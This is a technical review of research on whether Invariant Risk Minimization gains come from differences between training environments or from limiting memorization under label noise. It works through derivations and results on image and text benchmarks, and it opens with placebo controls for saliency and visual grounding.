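Random cues do not always work as well as real ones. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) trained image classifiers to focus on the image regions people looked at, then replaced the human maps with random noise to test whether the method was only regularizing the network. Noise did far worse than the human maps. However, in synthetic face detection, a plain Gaussian blob improved on ordinary training, so some of the benefit on that task may not require human knowledge.

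*From Attribution to Action* (2025) reports a result between these extremes. A classifier trained to focus on the brighter pixels of an image, whatever they showed, did better than one trained without guidance. Training with masks of the task-relevant regions improved performance further. If the experiment had compared only the relevant masks with no guidance, the whole gain would have seemed to come from relevance.

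Current vision-language models, which combine a language model with an image encoder, still rely heavily on language priors, according to several analyses cited in *Watch Before You Answer* (2026). Training them to locate the evidence in the image has had mixed results. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026), a reward for drawing accurate boxes around objects raised average accuracy, but a similar reward for marking points had no clear benefit. *CAMAL* (2026), which trains attention with object masks, mainly improved the attention itself, and its accuracy gains were modest and depended on the task. A survey, *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), reports evidence that grounding objectives do not make models invent fewer objects.

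Placebos can also test a trained model. Some models crop parts of an image while they reason, and *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) replaced those crops with the wrong region or with noise to see whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the crop. The model trained in that paper was generally affected more by the replacements than the comparison models were, which is direct evidence that it used its crops.

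## Whether IRM uses the environments or only limits memorization

The results with random cues also raise the question of whether IRM benefits from the information in its environment labels. The IRMv1 penalty could raise OOD accuracy by exposing features whose reliability differs between environments. It could also only make individual training examples harder to memorize, which might help even if the environment labels were random. Qiao and Low argue for the memorization explanation, while experiments that change only how much the environments differ support the explanation based on feature reliability.

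### Why label noise makes ERM favour the spurious feature

Qiao and Low analyse a linear classifier with far more features than training examples. A few features are invariant and predict the true label perfectly. A few are spurious and agree with the true label at a rate γ. The rest are irrelevant, but each example has a nearly unique pattern of them, so the classifier can memorize any one example by adding weight along that pattern. Each memorized example adds about the same amount, C, to the sum of the squared weights.

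Suppose random errors flip a share η of the n training labels. A classifier that uses only the invariant features must memorize the ηn flipped examples. One that uses only the spurious features must memorize

n[1 − γ + (2γ − 1)η]

examples, which is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) more. With 1,000 examples, γ = 0.99 and no noise, the spurious classifier memorizes 10 examples and the invariant one none. With 25% noise the counts are 255 and 250. The invariant classifier's advantage has halved, because some of the exceptions to the spurious correlation now have flipped labels that agree with it.

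When a linear classifier can fit every example, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. Using the invariant features usually takes larger weights, since they are harder to learn. The spurious classifier therefore has the smaller weights overall if

‖w_inv‖² − ‖w_spu‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C

where w_inv and w_spu are the weights on the invariant and the spurious features alone. More noise lowers the right-hand side and makes the condition easier to meet. More data raises it, so the harm should fade as the dataset grows.

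Qiao and Low checked this in a simulation with 1,000 examples, γ = 0.99 and 3,000 irrelevant features. Without noise, ERM classified even the exceptions in the test set almost perfectly. As the noise increased, its error on the exceptions rose much faster than its error on the majority. Extra data reduced both errors. The theorem compares two extreme classifiers, but training usually finds one that mixes both kinds of feature. The theorem also suggests that weight decay would not solve the problem, because weight decay strengthens the same preference for small weights.

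### How the penalty reverses the gradient

IRMv1 changes this process because its penalty can oppose the ordinary gradient. Take a single example with label y, and write φ for its logit and σ(φ) for the probability of label 1. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to φ is

σ(φ) − y

and the derivative inside the IRMv1 penalty, taken with respect to the dummy classifier, is

g = φ[σ(φ) − y]

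The objective for this example is the loss plus λg². Differentiating λg² gives 2λg times the derivative of g, which is

σ(φ) − y + φσ(φ)(1 − σ(φ))

Both terms of the total contain the factor σ(φ) − y. Taking it out leaves the ordinary gradient multiplied by

α = 1 + 2λφ[σ(φ) − y + φσ(φ)(1 − σ(φ))]

When α is negative, a training step moves the logit in the opposite direction from ERM. The table shows α for an example with label 1 and λ = 100.

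| Logit φ | Probability of label 1 | α | Effect of a training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 187 | raises the logit, much faster than ERM |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | raises the logit, as in ERM |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | −25 | lowers the logit |
| 1 | 0.73 | −13.5 | lowers the logit |
| 2 | 0.88 | 37 | raises the logit, faster than ERM |
| 5 | 0.99 | 28 | raises the logit, faster than ERM |

The penalty resists the ordinary loss over only part of the range. For label 1, the square bracket equals (1 − σ(φ))(φσ(φ) − 1), which turns positive once φ exceeds about 1.28, a probability of 0.78. Above that point, the penalty and the ordinary loss both push the example towards certainty. The penalty peaks at φ ≈ 1.28, where it adds about 7.8 to the objective, compared with an ordinary loss of 0.69 at φ = 0. It then falls back towards zero as φ grows, which is the interpolation problem again. Qiao and Low suggest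 that only patterns shared by most of the data carry examples past the peak.

### From one example to a whole environment

The formula treats one example as an entire environment. The real penalty squares the average of g over all n examples in an environment, written g_e. Its contribution to the gradient for example i is then

(2λ/n) · g_e · [σ(φ_i) − y_i + φ_iσ(φ_i)(1 − σ(φ_i))]

The environment's average, g_e, now replaces the example's own g. For an example with label 1 and a logit of 1, the penalty lowers the logit if the model is underconfident in that environment as a whole, raises it if the model is overconfident there, and has no effect if g_e is zero.

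The difference is large for a good predictor. Suppose a network uses only the digit's shape in Colored MNIST, where shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, and gives every image a logit of 1.1 or −1.1. These logits correspond to 75% confidence, which matches the network's accuracy, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero. If every image were its own environment, the average penalty at λ = 100 would be about 23. This per-image penalty would penalize the predictor that IRM is meant to find.

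The single-example effect returns in small batches, but using two half-batches removes it on average. A weaker effect remains. As a network starts to fit wrong labels, its training accuracy rises above its confidence, so g_e becomes negative and the penalty grows. The network can avoid this by raising its confidence as fast as its accuracy. This mechanism does not require the environments to differ, so it should still work with random environment labels.

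V-REx, which penalizes differences in risk, needs a separate argument. Qiao and Low show that it multiplies the gradient from environment e by

1 + 2λ(R_e − R̄)

where R̄ is the average risk across the training environments. With λ = 100, this is negative once R_e falls more than 0.005 below the average, and training then undoes part of what it learned in that environment. They suppose that memorizing an example lowers the risk only in its own environment and that later steps reverse it. But if the network memorizes at the same rate in every environment, the risks fall together and the factor stays near 1.

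### Colored MNIST with less and more noise

Qiao and Low varied the 25% label noise that Arjovsky and colleagues built into Colored MNIST. They trained small convolutional networks for 5,000 steps, searched hyperparameters with DomainBed, and validated on the test environment.

The first three columns of the table show test accuracy in percent. The last two show how often the network reproduced the wrong labels of mislabelled training images, as a measure of memorization. Mixup, a generic regularizer, trains on blends of two examples.

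| Method | No noise | 10% noise | 25% noise | Wrong labels fitted, 10% noise | Wrong labels fitted, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.1 | 77.8 | 39.5 | 31.7 | 74.5 |
| Mixup | 97.3 | 82.3 | 24.7 | 22.1 | 77.7 |
| Group DRO | 97.3 | 84.5 | 48.3 | 15.7 | 54.5 |
| V-REx | 96.7 | 84.1 | 57.8 | 16.6 | 41.2 |
| IRM | 96.8 | 86.5 | 73.2 | 16.6 | 26.8 |

IRM had no advantage over ERM without label noise, even though the colour correlation still reversed in the test data. It led ERM by 8.7 points with 10% label noise and by 33.7 points with 25%. When Qiao and Low extended training to 20,000 steps, ERM, Mixup and group DRO memorized the wrong labels, while IRM and V-REx with strong penalties memorized far fewer of them.

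These results fit the memorization account, but label noise also changes which feature is the better predictor. If colour is based on the noisy label, as in the original design, shape predicts the training labels better than colour only when the noise is below 15%. At 25%, ERM would favour colour even with unlimited data and no memorization. The 10% column is a fairer test of the memorization account, and IRM's lead there is much smaller.

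The measure of memorization has the same weakness, because under that design a network that used only colour would give 85% of the mislabelled images their wrong label without memorizing any. ERM's 74.5% may therefore reflect its use of colour more than memorization, and IRM's 26.8% may mean that it stopped using colour. Mixup's poor result at 25% noise also shows that not every regularizer reproduces IRM's gain.

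### Photographs and comments

The advantage did not carry over to real data. Qiao and Low built Waterbirds+ and CelebA+ by splitting each original dataset into two environments. Both environments have the same number of majority examples, but one has twice as many minority examples as the other. They did the same with CivilComments, a set of online comments that models classify as toxic or not, and used mentions of Black identity to define the groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

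| Method | Waterbirds+, no noise | Waterbirds+, 10% noise | CelebA+, no noise | CelebA+, 10% noise | CivilComments+, no noise | CivilComments+, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 | 64.6 | 71.7 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 59.8 |
| IRM | 78.5 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 62.4 | 60.3 | 54.8 |
| V-REx | 78.3 | 66.6 | 73.9 | 69.9 | 64.5 | 58.7 |
| Group DRO | 82.6 | 65.6 | 71.9 | 61.7 | 73.3 | 60.2 |

IRM beat ERM in only one of the six columns, and its 3.7-point lead there is within the variation between runs. V-REx beat ERM on both image datasets with 10% noise, but not on the comments.

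Added noise hurt all five methods to a similar degree on datasets whose environments are different kinds of picture or different camera locations. With 25% noise, IRM scored 71.0% on PACS and ERM scored 74.5%. Qiao and Low report that Mixup did best overall in this comparison, with ERM close behind.

On Waterbirds+ with 10% noise, IRM fitted 27.3% of the wrong labels and ERM 28.3%. With 25% noise, IRM fitted slightly more than ERM. IRM therefore did not limit memorization here, so its failure to improve accuracy is weak evidence about whether limiting memorization would help. Qiao and Low point to early stopping and to pretraining, which lets networks reach good accuracy in few steps.

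The environments were also very similar. The group counts show that background and bird type agree in 96.6% of the images in one Waterbirds+ environment and 93.4% in the other. The corresponding difference on CelebA+ is about half a percentage point, although Qiao and Low put both differences below two points. In Colored MNIST the difference is ten points. If IRM depends on differences between environments, Waterbirds+ and CelebA+ gave it little to use.

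### Changing only the difference between environments

In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) tested whether IRM's performance depends on how much the training environments differ. They kept 25% label noise in Colored MNIST and an average agreement of 80% between colour and label, but varied the gap in agreement between the two training environments. With a gap of 20 points, colour agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The pooled data have the same composition at every gap, so a method that only limits memorization should do about equally well at all of them.

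IRM's test accuracy rose steadily with the gap. It passed ERM as soon as there was any gap and exceeded 50% once the gap reached five points. At large gaps it approached the 70.6% of a network trained without colour. Resistance to noise alone was therefore not enough to make the network classify by shape. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) likewise reports that invariant learning's performance depends strongly on how much the training environments differ.

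A second experiment by Choe and colleagues is even harder to explain by memorization. They returned the colour agreement to 80% and 90% and moved label noise from one environment to the other, keeping the average at 25%, so the reliability of shape also differed between environments.

- With equal noise in both environments, IRM scored 66.2%.
- With a difference of five points, it scored 70.4%.
- With a difference of ten points, when shape varied as much as colour, it scored about 50%.
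- With larger differences, its accuracy fell towards ERM's, as the network came to rely on colour.

The total amount of noise did not change, so a limit on memorization cannot account for the switch from shape to colour. IRM relied on whichever feature varied less, which is good evidence that it uses the environments. But this also means that if one hospital labels its scans less carefully than another, the true signs of disease will look unstable, and IRM may rely on a spurious feature that both hospitals share.

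A difference between environments is not always enough for IRM to outperform ERM. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes experiments in which each digit class had two colours. One split had colour ratios of 60:40 and 40:60, and another had four environments, each with a fixed colour per class. IRM did no better than ERM on either split, although a network trained on grey images solved the task. The theory predicts this result if the classes shared no colours, because each colour would then identify its class perfectly in every training environment. Only the frequency of the colours would change, so colour would itself be an invariant predictor.

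### Text classifiers with little room to memorize

The text experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues come close to ruling out memorization as an explanation for IRM's gains of 6.9 to 58.1 points on reversed correlations. They trained only a linear classifier on the 768 output features of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that they kept frozen. A classifier with so few weights cannot memorize more than a small part of any of their three datasets, which had between 70,000 and 101,000 training texts. On data like the training set, IRM lost 2.2 to 11.7 points, as expected if it stopped using a useful but unstable feature.

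Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the gap between environments while keeping the average fixed. In one setting, the marker words that depend on the label had agreement rates of 75% and 95% in the two environments. IRM's OOD accuracy tended to rise with the gap, and even small gaps helped. They state that IRM reduces to ERM when the environments are identical.

Their noise experiment further distinguishes the two explanations. They added label noise before inserting the markers, so the noise made the text less informative but left the markers as reliable as before. The table shows OOD accuracy in percent at λ = 100, averaged over the correlation strengths they tried.

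| Dataset | ERM, no added noise | IRM, no added noise | ERM, 25% noise | IRM, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 80.7 | 73.3 | 30.9 | 80.5 |
| Book reviews | 41.2 | 67.6 | 6.1 | 67.2 |
| Film genres | 51.6 | 68.5 | 7.5 | 73.8 |

ERM's accuracy fell sharply as noise increased, as it did on Colored MNIST, even though the classifier had little capacity to memorize. IRM's growing advantage under noise therefore does not prove that it works by limiting memorization. IRM also outperformed ERM on two of the datasets without added noise. But helpfulness votes and film genres are hard to predict perfectly from text, and Qiao and Low count such uncertainty as a form of label noise.

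### How the penalty weight was chosen

The size of these gains depends partly on λ. Grunenwald and colleagues compared OOD accuracy at λ values of 50, 75, 100 and 125 and chose 100, which was best or nearly best in 31 of 48 cases. They therefore tuned IRM on data with the reversed correlation, which a real user would not have. ERM has no λ to tune in this way.

For label-dependent markers and selection effects, the choice of λ makes little difference to the conclusion, because IRM beat ERM at almost every value Grunenwald and colleagues tried. The results for a hidden common cause are less secure. In the table from the λ search, ERM beat IRM under this mechanism for every dataset, noise level and λ, by as little as one point on film genres. But in the main results IRM is ahead by 6.9 to 45.5 points, and Grunenwald and colleagues write in the accompanying text that IRM won consistently. They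 do not explain the contradiction.

They also compared IRM only with ERM, and gave both the same weak weight decay. A baseline with stronger weight decay or early stopping would show how much a generic regularizer could achieve on the same features. Freezing the encoder makes the experiment informative about the mechanism but less informative about practice, because developers usually train the whole network.

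### Biographies and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues then tested two less artificial correlations. Bias in Bios contains about 397,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. They paired majority-male professions with majority-female ones and trained classifiers to tell the two apart. They resampled the data so that gender matched the typical gender of the profession in 99% of one training environment and 80% of the other, but never in the test data. They also flipped 25% of the training labels, because the text otherwise identifies professions too easily for gender to matter.

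Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average OOD accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. The gains ranged from 6.6 points for DJs and paralegals, where results varied widely between runs, to 57.1 points for professors and psychologists. The average gain was 43.9 points for the five pairs with the most similar biographies and 26.9 points for the five with the least similar. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% with ERM to 47.1% with IRM, which is still below chance.

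The correlation between gender and profession occurs naturally, but its strength in each environment was set artificially. Some training environments may have had little more than 1,000 biographies each, and a linear classifier with 768 inputs can memorize much of a dataset that small. Limiting memorization could therefore explain more of the gain here than in the larger text datasets. IRM used λ = 1,000, ten times the earlier value. Grunenwald and colleagues justify this by the strength of the profession-related text, but don't describe a search over values of λ.

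A stronger penalty reduced accuracy on the other dataset, ActorCorr, which consists of film reviews. In the training set, 5% of the reviews mention an inserted actor, with Morgan Freeman paired with positive reviews and Adam Sandler with negative ones. This pairing held in every such review in one environment and in 85% of them in the other. The table gives accuracy in percent on three versions of the test reviews.

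| Training | No actor inserted | Actor matches sentiment | Actor contradicts sentiment | All versions pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9 | 87.0 | 57.4 | 73.9 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 67.1 | 70.4 |

IRM depended less on the actor and scored better when the actor was misleading, but it lost 4.3 points on ordinary reviews. We would not expect the better score with misleading actors if the penalty had only made every prediction less confident, because the predicted labels would stay the same. With λ = 10, pooled accuracy was 74.5%, slightly above ERM's, but a misleading actor still lowered accuracy by an average of 14.6 points, compared with 18.6 for ERM.

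The average drop of only 4.9 points at λ = 100 overstates IRM's success, because the actors still affected accuracy in both classes and the two effects partly cancelled out. When the wrong actor appeared, accuracy fell by 14.8 points on negative reviews and rose by 5.1 on positive reviews. At λ = 75, it fell by 12.4 points on negative reviews and rose by 0.1 on positive reviews, so the stronger penalty made the model more sensitive to the actors in both classes.

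### Training the whole language model

IRM's gains have been smaller when researchers trained the full network. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, tested IRM on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They first used a toy version in which each sentence was a single letter plus a misleading marker. When the marker was reversed, ERM scored 0% and IRM scored 100%.

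They then added markers to real sentence pairs and trained BERT. The marker agreed with the label in 70% of one training environment and 90% of the other. When the marker was always wrong, ERM scored 79.2%, IRM 83.5% and a model trained without markers 88.9%, so IRM closed less than half of the gap between ERM and the model trained without markers. BERT could predict the label from the sentences alone about 90% of the time, better than the marker's average of 80%, so ERM training encouraged less dependence on the marker than in the toy version.

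With a simple model, IRM can do about as well as training on unaltered data. Choe and colleagues added full stops to positive sentences and exclamation marks to negative ones, with 25% label noise. When the punctuation was reversed, a model that used only the average of the word vectors scored 61.4% with IRM and 30.4% with ERM, while a model trained on unaltered data scored 61.5%. The BERT experiment used a different amount of label noise as well as a different model, so the comparison does not show which of the two matters more.

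IRM had less of an advantage with natural biases. The second sentence in a pair often suggests the answer by itself, for example through a negation word. Dranker and colleagues trained a model on only that sentence and used its predictions to sort examples by whether the bias pointed to the right answer. They then built environments where it did for 70% and 90% of the biased examples.

| Test examples | ERM | IRM |
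|---|---|---|
| Bias points to the right answer | 97.4 | 91.4 |
| No clear bias | 84.5 | 82.6 |
| Bias points to the wrong answer | 62.6 | 65.1 |

The 2.5-point gain on misleading examples is about as large as the variation between IRM runs, and IRM lost six points where the bias was helpful. Human annotators also disagreed more often about the misleading examples, so part of the remaining error may be unrelated to the bias. The gain was 1.5 points for the bias towards "yes" when two sentences share many words. On two separately built test sets, IRM did worse than ERM on HANS and no better on RevisedPremises.

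Dranker and colleagues find that IRM does well when many examples contain the biased feature, the feature strongly predicts the label, and the training set is large. When they reduced any of these three, IRM became less stable and often did worse than ERM. In some runs, accuracy fell to near chance even on the training data, as if the network gave the same output for every input.

If IRM only limits memorization, it should help most when data are scarce, as a generic regularizer would, and in Qiao and Low's theory more data reduces the harm that noise does to ERM. With natural biases, Dranker and colleagues found the reverse, with ERM doing better on small datasets and IRM doing better only on larger ones. But with the artificial markers, IRM's lead seemed to shrink as the data grew. The collapsed runs also lowered IRM's results on small datasets, so this is at best suggestive evidence against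 the memorization account.

In slides on their work, Choe and colleagues warn that IRMv1 does not apply directly to many real datasets and can be very unstable to train. They add that ERM may work just as well when the training data are diverse enough for IRM. Qiao and Low similarly conjecture that when spurious correlations differ across several environments, they may together be harder for a network to exploit than the invariant features.

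### Shuffled environment labels

A placebo control for IRM would assign examples to environments at random and keep the training data, the network and λ the same. Qiao and Low, Choe et al., Dranker et al. and Grunenwald et al. do not report such a run. The closest substitutes are the experiments with identical environments, because a random split also gives every environment the same correlation, apart from chance differences.

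Those experiments suggest that IRM's gains come from the environments, though the evidence has gaps. Grunenwald and colleagues' classifier had little capacity to memorize, so its reduction to ERM does not rule out that the penalty affects memorization in larger networks. The network in Choe and colleagues' experiment could memorize, and its accuracy stayed below 50% when the difference between environments was small. If we shuffled the original Colored MNIST, two environments of 25,000 images would typically differ by about 0.3 points by chance, which their results indicate is far too little for IRM to beat random guessing.

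A direct test would be to train IRM on Colored MNIST with real and with shuffled environment labels, at 10% and 25% label noise. The comparison should include ERM with weight decay or early stopping, adjusted until its training accuracy matches IRM's. If IRM kept most of its lead over ERM with shuffled environments, the gain would come mostly from generic regularization. Memorization can be measured separately from the use of colour by counting fitted wrong labels only on images whose colour disagrees with the wrong label. Neither shape nor colour points to the wrong label on those images, so a network can fit it only by memorizing.
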